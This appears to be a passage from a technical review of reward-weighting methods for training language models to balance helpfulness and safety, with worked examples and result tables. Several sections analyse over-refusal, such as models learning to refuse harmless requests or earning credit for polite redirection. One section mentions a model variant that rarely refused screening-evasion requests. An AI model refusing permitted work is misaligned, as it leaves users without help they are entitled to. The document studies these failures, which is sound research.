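The table doesn't include the plain sum R − C with equal fixed weights. This omission matters more because the update formula in the paper's appendix applies the weights found from the normalised gradients to the *original* losses. With two objectives and p = 1, those weights are always one half each, so taken literally the formula is an equal-weight sum that never adapts. With p = 2, the same formula would give weights of 0.24 and 0.76 in the two-gradient example and would lower helpfulness. The appendix may have left out the normalisation, but a reader can't tell from the formula whether the best all-round result in the table needed an adaptive weight.

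### P-GAPO and fixed weights

Li and colleagues do compare fixed weights with a variant called P-GAPO, which lets a user or developer state a preference. It normalises both gradients and adds them with chosen weights λ₁ and λ₂:

λ₁ · g₁/|g₁| + λ₂ · g₂/|g₂|

These λs are fixed preferences, unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF. The paper compares P-GAPO with MORLHF, which applies the weights to the rewards, by training a model with each method at helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO generally did better at 0.4 and 0.6, while MORLHF did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Both beat rewarded soups, which merge separately trained models.

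Li and colleagues explain the results at the extremes by arguing that MORLHF can pursue the favoured objective directly, without the complications of balancing. This fits the formula, because normalising makes a small gradient count for as much as a large one, and a user who cares mostly about safety may not want a weak helpfulness signal amplified.

The comparison is small, with four models per method, and the same nominal weight has a different effect in each method. In the two-gradient example, P-GAPO with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 gives the original gradients shares of 67% and 33%. A fairer test would compare the fronts at many more weights, including fixed weights between the four tested.

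### Mathematics and SQL

Lu and colleagues tested their rule on mathematics and database code, so their results bear only indirectly on dialogue. In the main experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for correctness, brevity and clarity. A response counted as clear if it contained explicit steps marked by words such as "first" and "second". They compared their rule with three fixed sets of weights, using GRPO and two simpler algorithms. These were REINFORCE, the basic policy update, and RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

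| Algorithm and weights | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed | 83.0–83.6% | 831–861 | 94.8–96.0% |
| GRPO, gradient-based | 83.6% | 650 | 98.0% |
| REINFORCE, fixed | 75.5–76.4% | 1,336–1,375 | 82.5–85.0% |
| REINFORCE, gradient-based | 80.2% | 1,202 | 86.8% |
| RLOO, fixed | 81.5–83.0% | 824–1,100 | 90.5–94.0% |
| RLOO, gradient-based | 82.0% | 701 | 98.0% |

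The ranges cover the three fixed settings. With GRPO and REINFORCE, the adaptive rule matched or beat all three on every measure. With RLOO, its responses were slightly less accurate but shorter and clearer. Each figure is an average over the checkpoints on a run's Pareto front, so it doesn't describe one finished model.

The weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy, whose weight kept growing. Lu and colleagues explain that the policy learns to be brief early in training, while accuracy takes continued training. They also found that training for accuracy alone and clarity alone produced similar policies, whereas training for conciseness alone produced a different one. Accuracy and clarity therefore reinforce each other in the formula for Iᵢ.

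None of the fixed settings gave conciseness a weight below 0.25. A run with the conciseness weight fixed at 0.2 from the start would have shown whether changing the weights helped or whether 0.2 was just a better choice.

The rule reached its front in about six fewer training steps on average, out of roughly 70. But the steps were slow, and runs took an average of 24 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 14 for the paper's other method, which adapts rewards to training progress and doesn't need separate gradients.

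The experiment most relevant to safety used SafeSQL, a benchmark in which a model writes code for database queries. The code should retrieve the right data and resist injection attacks, in which an attacker hides commands in the input. The gradient-based rule gave the best overall trade-off between accuracy and security. Unlike the serial-killer question, however, this task doesn't force a choice between goals, because a query can be both correct and secure.

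Lu and colleagues report that their methods helped little when objectives truly conflicted. With Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter responses consistently meant lower accuracy, and adapting the weights brought limited gains. This suggests the methods may also help little with harmful requests, where helpfulness and safety conflict most. The result is less relevant to over-refusal of harmless requests, where a better policy could improve both.

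### PAMA: using advantages instead of gradients

Computing a separate gradient for each reward takes a lot of memory and computation when the model has billions of parameters. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) avoids this with a method called PAMA. PAMA takes MGDA's problem and replaces the objective with an upper bound that contains advantages, which are single numbers, instead of gradients. A formula then gives the solution directly, without a search.

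PAMA first sets every negative advantage to zero, then trains on the smallest of the resulting values. If a response beats expectations by 3 points on helpfulness and 0.5 on safety, its combined advantage is 0.5. If it falls below expectations on safety at all, its combined advantage is zero, however helpful it is. Training reinforces only responses that are better than expected on both helpfulness and safety. It never directly lowers the probability of a harmful response, which falls only as other responses become more likely.

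He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, but the earlier example of responses A, B and C suggests a problem with the claim. A scores (10, 0), B scores (0, 10) and C scores (4, 4). If all three are equally likely, the average is about (4.67, 4.67). A is above average only on helpfulness, B only on safety and C on neither, so all three combined advantages are zero and, apart from the KL penalty, training stops. Yet moving probability from C to A and B in equal parts would raise both averages, so the policy is not Pareto stationary. The bound can be zero for each response separately even when a change to the whole policy would help.

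The largest experiment trained LLaMA-2 7B to give harmless and long responses:

| Test reward | MGDA variant | Fixed weights | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| Length | 9.08 | 5.35 | 3.14 |

In these results, PAMA scored highest on harmlessness and lowest on length. He and Maghsudi describe it as optimising both objectives effectively, but there is no evidence that this trade-off is better than the others. The experiment used one random seed, and length is a poor stand-in for helpfulness. Results were stronger with GPT-2, a much smaller model, where PAMA beat fixed weights over eight seeds on both positive sentiment (2.32 against 1.62) and length (1.42 against 1.23).

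PAMA did badly in Lu and colleagues' mathematics experiments. With GRPO, it averaged 36% accuracy and 1,934 tokens per response, close to the limit of 2,048. Lu's team wrote their own implementation, which may contain mistakes, because the original code wasn't public. But the rule itself could also explain the result. If every response in a group gets the same clarity score, all the clarity advantages are zero, so the smallest advantage is also zero and the policy learns nothing about accuracy from that group.

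### Handling conflict without reward models

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient methods to DPO, which trains directly on annotators' choices. Its method, RACO, computes one DPO loss from the helpfulness choices and another from the harmlessness choices, so it needs no reward or cost model. The developer supplies the weights.

RACO builds on conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a 2021 method that starts from the weighted gradient and adds a correction that favours the objective that would improve least. A constant c sets the length of the correction relative to the length of the weighted gradient.

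With the same g₁ and g₂, and weights of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on safety, the weighted gradient is (−0.2, 1.6), which would lower helpfulness by 0.2 and raise safety by 3.3. With c = 0.4, the correction adds a vector of length 0.64 along g₁, so the update becomes (0.44, 1.6). Helpfulness would then rise by 0.44 instead of falling, while the gain in safety would shrink slightly to 2.98.

CAGrad's correction can point partly against the developer's weighted gradient. In a toy example by Chen and colleagues, the developer gives one objective a weight of 5%, but CAGrad gives it 69% of the correction. RACO caps each objective's coefficient in the correction at its weight. In the example, this lowers the 69% to 5% and leaves the other objective's 31% unchanged, so the correction points almost the same way as the weighted gradient.

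Chen and colleagues prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, any point RACO converges to is a critical point of the same weighted loss that ordinary DPO with those weights would minimise. If the problem has a single optimum, both methods reach the same policy by different paths. The toy example has a single optimum, where the weighted loss is 0.199. After 100 steps, ordinary gradient descent had reached 0.20, RACO 0.22 and CAGrad without the cap 0.27. The path could matter for a real network, because training stops early and can get stuck in many places. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover the small random batches used in real training.

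The experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness used the BeaverTails data and four versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Two judge models scored the results, and RACO had a better Pareto front overall than either baseline, one of which was DPO with an ordinary weighted loss. When harmlessness had a high weight, RACO was slightly less harmless than the baselines but much more helpful.

GPT-5.1 then compared responses, under instructions to put harmlessness first. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO's win rates ranged from 53% to 77% across eight comparisons. With equal weights, its win rate was above 50% in five of eight. The percentages are all consistent with a test set of 83 prompts, in which case a win rate of 53% or 47% would be hard to tell from a tie. RACO also has a setting, c, that the ordinary weighted loss doesn't have, and Chen and colleagues chose its value separately for different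 models, from 0.4 to 0.8.

### Shortcuts and what they cost

One gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB of memory at two bytes per number, and these methods need one gradient per objective. Li and colleagues therefore compute GAPO's weights from the last layer only. Lu and colleagues use layers 10 to 25, reasoning that middle layers hold the most general knowledge.

Both choices weaken the theory. The inner product of two full gradients is the sum of the inner products in each layer. If the last layer contributes +1 and the rest −5, the full gradients conflict, but a method that uses only the last layer will treat them as compatible. MGDA's guarantee that both scores improve then no longer holds for the whole model. None of these papers reports how often the inner products differ in sign between layers.

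Clipping can also break Lu and colleagues' derivation, which requires the helpfulness and safety gradients to add up to the gradient of the summed advantage. PPO ignores a response's advantage once the policy has moved far enough in the direction that advantage favours, so whether it clips depends on the advantage's sign. Suppose a token's probability has already risen by 30%, with a limit of 20%, and its advantages are +2 for helpfulness and −1 for safety. The sum is +1, so PPO clips it and the token contributes nothing to the gradient. If the two gradients are computed separately, PPO clips the +2 but keeps the −1, so the token still lowers its own probability.

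Lu and colleagues dealt with this by setting the clipping limit to 100, which in practice turns clipping off, and by leaving the KL penalty out of the separate rewards. Removing the limit had ruined training in Schulman and colleagues' robotics tests, but Lu and colleagues' results improved without it, perhaps because they also capped the length of each gradient. GRPO also breaks the addition by dividing by the standard deviation of the total, so the derivation fits REINFORCE better than GRPO.

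### How much safety is enough

The main objection to all these rules is that a gradient gives the slope of an objective but not its level. MGDA, GAPO and Lu and colleagues' rule would choose the same weights for a policy that is harmful 30% of the time and one that is harmful 3% of the time if their gradients were the same. Safe RLHF, by contrast, uses the level, raising the safety weight when average cost is above the limit.

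The objectives conflict most sharply when a policy has one parameter and either answers a harmful request or refuses it. Any step that makes the policy safer makes it less helpful, so with the earlier scores of (10, 0) and (0, 10) the two gradients are exact opposites. MGDA and GAPO give each gradient a weight of one half, so the update is zero. Lu and colleagues' I is zero for both objectives, so weights that start equal stay equal, and the update is again zero. A policy that answers 95% of the time therefore stays at that rate, as does one that answers 5% of the time. Both policies are Pareto optimal, though a developer would care a great deal which one they got.

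The size of a gradient is also an ambiguous sign of progress. If the policy refuses a harmful request with probability p, and safety is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, the gradient is p(1 − p). It is largest at p = 0.5 and equally small at p = 0.02 and p = 0.98. A rule that gives more weight to large gradients will therefore neglect safety both when the policy is almost always safe and when it is almost always unsafe, though this is reasonable only when the policy is safe. MGDA will tend to give safety a high weight in both cases. None of these rules can distinguish the two cases without using the scores.

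P-GAPO and RACO answer the objection by having a person choose the balance between objectives, while using the gradients to handle differences in scale and conflicts. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a sexually explicit scene. The RACO model trained with 80% of the weight on harmlessness simply refuses, while the one trained with equal weights refuses but offers to help with a romantic scene instead. When another user describes accidentally kicking a classmate and pretending it hadn't happened, both models give useful advice.

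This is a good way to decide whose values to use, but it brings back a fixed weight and doesn't specify the amount of harm. A preference of 0.8 for safety might produce harmful responses 1% of the time with one dataset and 10% with another. Li and colleagues add that there is no widely used way to check whether a model's responses match a stated preference. A developer who needs to keep the rate of harmful responses below a limit would have to train at several preferences and measure the results, or add a rule that raises the safety preference whenever the measured rate is too high.

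## Setting the weights from training progress or from the prompt

Gradient methods need extra computation and don't use the policy's current scores. Other rules set the weights from those scores or from the prompt, and most add little computation to training.

### The hypervolume rule

Besides their gradient rule, Lu and colleagues proposed a rule based on hypervolume, the measure mentioned earlier for comparing Pareto fronts. With two objectives, hypervolume is an area on a graph. For example, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, a training run might produce two good checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) at (0.8, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.7). Each checkpoint covers the rectangle between its point and a reference point, here (0, 0). The rectangles have areas of 0.24 and 0.28 and overlap by 0.12, so the hypervolume is 0.24 + 0.28 − 0.12 = 0.40.

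A new checkpoint at (0.6, 0.6) covers a rectangle of area 0.36. The other two checkpoints already cover 0.30 of it, so the hypervolume rises by 0.06. A checkpoint at (0.3, 0.6) would add nothing, because (0.4, 0.7) beats it on both scores.

After each training step, the algorithm tests the policy on a validation set and computes the gain in hypervolume, ΔHV. It then multiplies every reward in the next step by

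0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV)

Tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the factor lies between 0.5 and 2. A gain of 0.06 gives a factor of 0.59. Lu and colleagues added the floor of 0.5 because rewards of zero made responses longer and worse. If all scores lie between 0 and 1 and the reference point is zero, the total gain over a run can't exceed 1, so the factor must be close to 0.5 for most of a long run.

The developer still chooses fixed weights. Lu and colleagues tried three sets of weights for accuracy, brevity and clarity: accuracy-focused (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), balanced (one third each) and efficiency-focused (0.25, 0.375, 0.375). Each cell shows the result with fixed weights alone, then with the hypervolume factor.

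| Algorithm and weights | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy-focused | 83.2% → 85.0% | 701 → 619 | 96.2% → 97.0% |
| GRPO, balanced | 83.2% → 82.5% | 687 → 683 | 93.5% → 95.5% |
| GRPO, efficiency-focused | 83.7% → 84.0% | 650 → 731 | 97.0% → 96.7% |
| REINFORCE, accuracy-focused | 78.9% → 80.5% | 837 → 827 | 97.7% → 98.8% |
| REINFORCE, balanced | 79.8% → 78.8% | 872 → 837 | 99.4% → 97.8% |
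| REINFORCE, efficiency-focused | 77.8% → 79.0% | 676 → 618 | 98.5% → 100% |
| RLOO, accuracy-focused | 82.7% → 82.9% | 677 → 813 | 96.5% → 94.0% |
| RLOO, balanced | 82.0% → 82.3% | 720 → 639 | 94.0% → 95.5% |
| RLOO, efficiency-focused | 83.0% → 84.3% | 565 → 700 | 96.7% → 98.0% |

The factor improved all three measures in four of the nine settings. With balanced weights, it improved all three under RLOO but lowered accuracy under GRPO and REINFORCE. Lu and colleagues found larger factors in the balanced REINFORCE run and suspect that these larger factors made the updates too aggressive. The rule barely changed training speed. Runs that used it reached their front 2.5 steps sooner with GRPO and 1 to 2 steps later with the other two algorithms.

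### One factor for every reward

Multiplying every reward by the same number leaves the balance between them unchanged. With a factor of 0.59, weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 become 0.295, 0.148 and 0.148, still in the ratio 2:1:1. In R − νC, the factor multiplies both terms, so ν stays the same.

With GRPO, the factor disappears altogether. If c is the factor and s_i the total reward of response i, the advantage is

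(c · s_i − c · mean) / (c · standard deviation) = (s_i − mean) / standard deviation

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, also note that GRPO's normalisation absorbs any constant scaling.

If an implementation subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before normalising, halving the rewards acts like doubling β. The effect would be small because β was only 0.001 in these experiments, so the GRPO differences in the table, including the 1.8-point gain in accuracy, are probably mostly variation between runs.

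With REINFORCE and RLOO, the factor doesn't cancel. It makes the next update larger after a checkpoint that extended the front, much like raising the learning rate. These results are noisy too. Identical REINFORCE runs converged at such different speeds that Lu and colleagues ran each setting three times and reported the fastest. The same accuracy-focused weights gave 837 tokens per response here but 1,375 in the gradient experiments, which used a different learning-rate schedule and no clipping. The hypervolume factor changed REINFORCE's response length by at most 58 tokens.

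### Weights from the room left to improve

The method in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, SA-MRPO, does change the relative weights. It normalises each reward separately, as GDPO does, and measures how close each one's average over the batch is to its maximum:

saturation s = (average − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

new weight = w · (1 − s)^γ

Here w is the developer's original weight and γ sets how strongly the rule reacts. Suppose safety and helpfulness have equal original weights, and their average scores are 0.95 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.75, safety's share of the total weight falls from 50% to 15%.

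Cutting the safety weight is sensible if the policy averages 0.95 because it refuses everything. But the same average could come from a batch in which 90% of the prompts are harmless and score 1, while the other 10% are harmful and score 0.5. The rule would then cut the safety weight on the prompts where the policy is unsafe. The paper acknowledges that nothing in the method requires the policy to keep doing well on an objective it has already mastered.

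The rule also needs a maximum that the policy can reach. If a safety model never scores a sensible response above 0.7, safety will always seem to have room for improvement.

### Weights from the spread of the scores

He and colleagues start from the observation that policies learn some rewards faster than others. Once nearly every response scores well on a reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise. Their method, SAW, gives each reward a weight proportional to its coefficient of variation over the batch:

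CV = standard deviation / mean

In the earlier egg-boiling example, separate normalisation magnified tiny differences between the safety scores of harmless answers. A batch of such scores has a CV of about 0.007, so SAW would reduce the safety weight to almost zero.

Because SAW divides by the mean, it can also distinguish a safety rate of 2% from one of 98%, which isn't possible using the size of a gradient. If safe responses score 1 and unsafe ones 0, the CV is √((1 − p)/p), where p is the safety rate. The CV is therefore 7 at a safety rate of 2% and 0.14 at 98%. With a CV of 0.5 for helpfulness, safety would get 93% of the weight at the 2% rate and 22% at the 98% rate.

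The safety weight still shrinks as violations become rarer, however severe they are, and at a safety rate of 99.9% it would be about 6%. SAW lets a developer multiply it by a fixed priority weight, but the developer then has to choose that number. Adding a constant to every score also changes the CV, so SAW measures scores from their lowest possible value, but a learned reward model's scores may have no lower bound.

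On a tool-calling benchmark, SAW raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points over equal weights and was slightly ahead of Lu and colleagues' gradient rule in all four comparisons. Its advantage in speed is more convincing. Each training step took less than 3% longer with SAW, compared with 159–189% longer with the gradient rule.

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, compute the spread for each prompt instead of the whole batch. They normalise each reward within the group and give it a weight proportional to w_kσ_k, where σ_k is that reward's standard deviation in the group. This looks like a different weighting for every prompt, but the σ_k in the weight cancels the σ_k in the normalisation. What remains is

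(weighted sum of rewards − its group mean) / (w₁σ₁ + … + w_nσ_n)

DVAO changes only the divisor. The numerator is the same as in plain GRPO with fixed weights, so the balance between the rewards is the same. In the earlier example of four responses with different spreads in helpfulness and safety, DVAO shrinks GRPO's advantages by a quarter, to −0.91, −0.55, 0.55 and 0.91, and the most helpful response, which is unsafe, still has the highest advantage.

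DVAO makes smaller updates than GRPO when the rewards disagree and the same update when they agree perfectly, which could make training more stable. In Jiang and colleagues' mathematics experiments with Qwen3-4B, DVAO averaged 42.2% accuracy, compared with 39.0% for GRPO on the summed rewards. GDPO got 13.4%, below the untrained model's 25.8%, so that run had probably gone wrong.

The paper on SA-MRPO compares all these methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with rewards for correct and short answers:

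| Training | Average accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

Here GDPO beat DVAO. SA-MRPO was the only method that more than made up for the accuracy lost to the brevity reward, but its lead over SAW could be due to chance, because each trained result averages only two or three runs and the standard deviation for the top two methods is about 2 points. None of these experiments included a safety reward, and once the policy has mostly learned an objective, neglecting it is far less risky for brevity than for safety.

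### Choosing the prompts instead of the weights

A developer can also leave the weights alone and change what the policy practises on. Liu, Huo and colleagues, in *MRACL*, do this with an adaptive curriculum. Before training, they sample four responses to each prompt and record the average score on every objective, which gives each prompt a position in a space of rewards. The average position of all the prompts stands for the policy's current ability. At each step, every prompt gets a priority score, where lower means more urgent:

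(1 − t/T) · distance from current ability + (t/T) · D − γ · recent improvement

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. Early in training, the rule favours prompts of typical difficulty. Later it relies on D, which is lowest for prompts with low scores that are balanced across the objectives. A bonus for rarely used prompts keeps the selection from narrowing too far. The algorithm then draws the next batch at random, giving more urgent prompts a higher probability, and updates the positions of the prompts it drew.

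Selecting prompts this way acts as a weight for the same reason that Bai and colleagues' prompt mix does. Suppose responses to one prompt differ only in helpfulness and responses to another differ only in safety. If the curriculum starts drawing the first prompt four times as often as the second, helpfulness gets four times the weight of safety, even though the reward formula hasn't changed.

GRPO weights prompts unequally even without a curriculum. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, each prompt's weight is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's success rate on it. A prompt that the policy handles safely half the time therefore gets about five times the weight of one it handles safely 1% of the time.

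MRACL's preference for balance could be a drawback for safety training. The formula for D is

D = (distance from the lowest possible scores) / (cos²θ + 0.5)

where θ is the angle between the prompt's scores and the direction in which all objectives improve equally. Take scores from 0 to 10. A prompt that the policy needlessly refuses might score 1 on helpfulness and 10 on harmlessness, which gives a D of 9.1. A prompt on which it already scores 9 on both has a D of 8.5. Late in training, this term therefore ranks the needless refusal as *less* urgent than a prompt the policy has almost mastered. It treats a harmful request that the policy fully answers, with the two scores reversed, in the same way.

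On UltraFeedback, a dataset with four objectives, MRACL converged 2.55 times as fast as training without a curriculum. The preparation took two hours, compared with about ten for training. The gains were smaller on a dataset with only two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. MRACL scored higher than the other methods on helpfulness but about the same on harmlessness, where scores were already above 9 out of 10 and so had little room to improve.

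### Letting the prompt decide which score counts

The earlier example about locks and phishing needed a different ν for each prompt, and the most direct solution is to make the weights depend on the prompt. In the simplest version, each prompt gets only one of the two scores.

Meta used a switch of this kind in 2023. The developers tagged prompts that might lead to unsafe responses. As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, the reward in the PPO stage was

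- the safety score, if the prompt had a tag or the response's safety score was below 0.15
- the helpfulness score otherwise

They then applied the inverse of σ to the result and standardised it, partly to keep it in proportion to the KL penalty.

On a tagged prompt like the serial-killer question, helpfulness has no influence, so the detailed answer can't score higher for being well organised. On other prompts, only the threshold of 0.15 guards against unsafe responses, and it misses many of them. In Meta's safety tests, 89% of the responses below it were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. The other 45% would receive a helpfulness score instead.

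The switch also puts two different scores on one scale. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a harmless but useless response might get 0.05 for helpfulness, so training would favour the unsafe response.

Kim and colleagues built a more recent version, TARS, for a small reasoning model. It uses the split scores described earlier, which rate safety on harmful prompts and task completion on harmless ones, and gives 0 to any response that lacks the required reasoning format. When they trained on harmful prompts alone, the model's reasoning became shorter and it began to refuse harmless requests. Adding harmless prompts prevented this, and including some harmless prompts that looked harmful reduced refusals further.

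In TARS, the share of harmful prompts acts as a hidden weight. When Kim and colleagues raised it from 10% to 90% of 2,000 prompts, the models became safer but refused more. Using one general reward model for every prompt produced nearly the same trade-off curve, so the main benefit of separate scores was covering a wider range of that curve.

In both designs, a misclassified prompt gets the wrong objective. If the question about killing a Linux process is labeled harmful, TARS gives a refusal and a correct answer the same full safety reward, so the policy learns nothing about being useful. If a request for a burglary guide is labeled harmless, the policy may get a higher reward for writing the guide. A weighted sum avoids this problem because it always counts both scores.

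The damage from the second error depends on the helpfulness model. TARS's general reward model apparently penalises harmful answers to some extent, since it came so close to the separate scores. A model that scores only helpfulness would reward the guide. A developer could make the switch gradual by using a classifier's estimated probability of harm, q, as the safety weight and 1 − q as the helpfulness weight. A harmful prompt with a q of 0.2 would then still get some safety signal, though perhaps not enough.

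A network could also learn the weights for each prompt, but it needs a suitable training target. Writing the phishing email scored 8 on helpfulness, while the safe response scored only 2 on safety (a cost of −2). If the network were trained only to maximise the combined reward, with weights that add up to 1, it would put all the weight on helpfulness because that gives the highest reward.

Human judgments of which response is better overall would be a more sensible target. But in the ENCORE experiments, the network that set weights for each prompt barely beat equal weights and did worse than ENCORE's fixed weights. Learning to balance helpfulness against safety may be even harder, because Dai and colleagues' annotators agreed less often on which response was better overall than on which was more helpful or which was safer.

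## Multiplying, gating and ranking instead of adding

Most of the methods so far keep the weighted sum and look for better weights. Developers can also change the formula. For GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, so the balance depended on the response, and nobody had to classify the prompt or train a network to choose weights.

### OpenAI's safe-completion reward

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, present the method as a replacement for refusal training, which teaches a model to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. That decision can depend on how the request is worded. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same figures on igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that began "Tell me how to light".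 GPT-5, which was trained with the new method, responded to the engineering version by withholding the figures, pointing to fire-safety standards and offering to draft a checklist for the supplier.

The reward for a response is

r = h · s

The safety score s is 1 if the response fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates the policy, and somewhere in between for minor violations. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A response can earn it through direct helpfulness (doing what the user asked) or indirect helpfulness (serving the user's wider interests, for example with a well-explained refusal and useful alternatives).

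The table compares the product with a sum that gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2. The scores are invented.

| Answer | h | s | 0.8h + 0.2s | h · s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1 | 0 | **0.80** | 0 |
| Safe but partial | 0.6 | 1 | 0.68 | **0.60** |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

The sum ranks the unsafe answer first, while the product ranks the partial one first. This difference is partly due to the weights, since a sum with a helpfulness weight below 0.71 would also rank the partial answer first.

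A fourth answer that is fully helpful but mildly unsafe, with h = 1 and s = 0.7, has a product of 0.7, which beats the partial answer's 0.6. A sum can be stricter here, because any helpfulness weight below 0.43 ranks the partial answer first. A developer who prefers the product could square the safety score, which cuts the fourth answer's product to 0.49, but the exponent then acts as a weight that someone has to choose.

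### A sum whose weights change with each response

For small changes in the two scores,

change in r ≈ s · (change in h) + h · (change in s)

This is a weighted sum in which each score's weight is the current value of the other score. For the unsafe answer, the weight on helpfulness is 0 and the weight on safety is 1, so making the answer more helpful does not increase the reward. For the flat refusal, the weight on helpfulness is 1 and the weight on safety is 0.1, so helpfulness gets 91% of the total weight. For the partial answer, helpfulness gets 62.5%.

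With a product, an answer therefore gains most from improving its lower score, such as safety when it is helpful but unsafe. The product can also select a compromise in a dent in the Pareto front, which no weighted sum can do. In the earlier example with scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the products are 0, 0 and 16, so the product selects (4, 4).

When scores are multiplied, the ranking of answers doesn't depend on the scores' units. Doubling every h doubles every reward, whereas in a sum it would give helpfulness more weight. But the ranking does depend on where zero is. Adding 1 to every helpfulness score gives the partial answer 1.6 and the mildly unsafe one 1.4, which reverses their order. A reward model trained only on comparisons has an arbitrary zero, so its raw scores are unsuitable for multiplication. Negative scores are worse, because an answer with −2 on helpfulness and −1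 on safety would get a reward of +2.

The design depends on counting indirect helpfulness, because the product is much higher for a refusal than for an unsafe answer only if the refusal is useful in some way. If h measured only whether the user got what they asked for, a refusal of the serial-killer question and a detailed answer to it would both score 0. Even the flat refusal in the table leads the unsafe answer by just 0.1. With β = 0.1, that lead multiplies the odds in favour of the refusal by only 2.7, while the partial answer's lead of 0.6 multiplies its odds by about 400.

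This may create a loophole because h is high if *either* kind of helpfulness is high. On a harmless request, a grader might give a polite redirection nearly as much credit as the answer the user wanted. The policy would then learn a friendlier form of over-refusal. Whether this happens depends on how well the grader judges when an alternative is a fair substitute.

### Results for safe-completions

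Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. Both versions had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other post-training data. Human reviewers then compared their responses to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, judging safety without seeing OpenAI's policy. Other reviewers made the same comparison between two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

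| | Refusal training | Safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Win rate on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The first two columns are the better evidence, because o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways. Safety rose slightly and helpfulness rose a lot. The share of responses that reviewers gave the lowest of four ratings, clearly unsafe, fell by a third.

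Automatic grading of about 9,000 prompts gave similar results. On openly malicious requests, average helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. Much of this gain probably reflects better refusals, because a flat refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety information 2, and one with concrete alternatives 3. The average also leaves out unsafe responses, so it doesn't cover the same prompts for both models.

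Safe-completion models' mistakes were also less serious. In the controlled experiment, safety got slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, but Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly mild. The reward could explain this, because a mild violation only lowers it, while a severe one reduces it to zero.

Biology is a hard test because the same detailed answer may help a student or someone planning an attack. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, including harmless ones that looked dangerous, the two controlled models were equally safe. Safe-completions raised helpfulness by about 0.5 points on the same scale. Among GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses, 14.7% posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3.

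Those results may not hold for later models. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without its separate biological classifiers, the model rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

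None of this shows that multiplying works better than adding. Before reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues trained the model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe partial answer, and a refusal with a redirection. They also rewrote the policy on wrongdoing so that it considers whether the *response* would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the *prompt* sought advice on wrongdoing. The baseline was a refusal-trained model whose reward depended on whether it had refused correctly, not on a weighted sum of h and s. A direct test would require training two models with the same examples, policy and graders, one on h · s and the other on a well-tuned sum.

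### Gates

A gate pays one reward only if another condition holds. The simplest safety gate is

r = h if s is at or above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold of 0.8, the mildly unsafe answer gets a reward of 0 and the partial answer ranks first with 0.6. The gate in effect rounds s to 0 or 1 before multiplying. GDPO used the same idea for mathematics, giving the length reward only when the answer was correct.

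Rounding discards the difference between safety scores of 0.79 and 0. Both answers receive zero reward, so if all of a policy's answers fall below the threshold, the reward doesn't train it to make them less harmful. Near the threshold, a small grading error can also reduce a good answer's reward to zero. This would happen often with a cost model as error-prone as that of Dai and colleagues.

Gates are more useful when two things are valuable only together. Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026), in *AUDITPLAN*, train a model to write a short hidden plan before each answer. The plan labels the request as benign, a jailbreak (an attempt to get around the safety rules) or an attempt to extract confidential instructions, and commits the model to answering, refusing or deflecting. Developers can check the plan automatically. Each response gets a base reward:

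| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plan | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong plan | −0.5 | 0 |

A plan in the wrong format gets 0. "Safe" here means the right behaviour for the prompt, so a needless refusal doesn't qualify.

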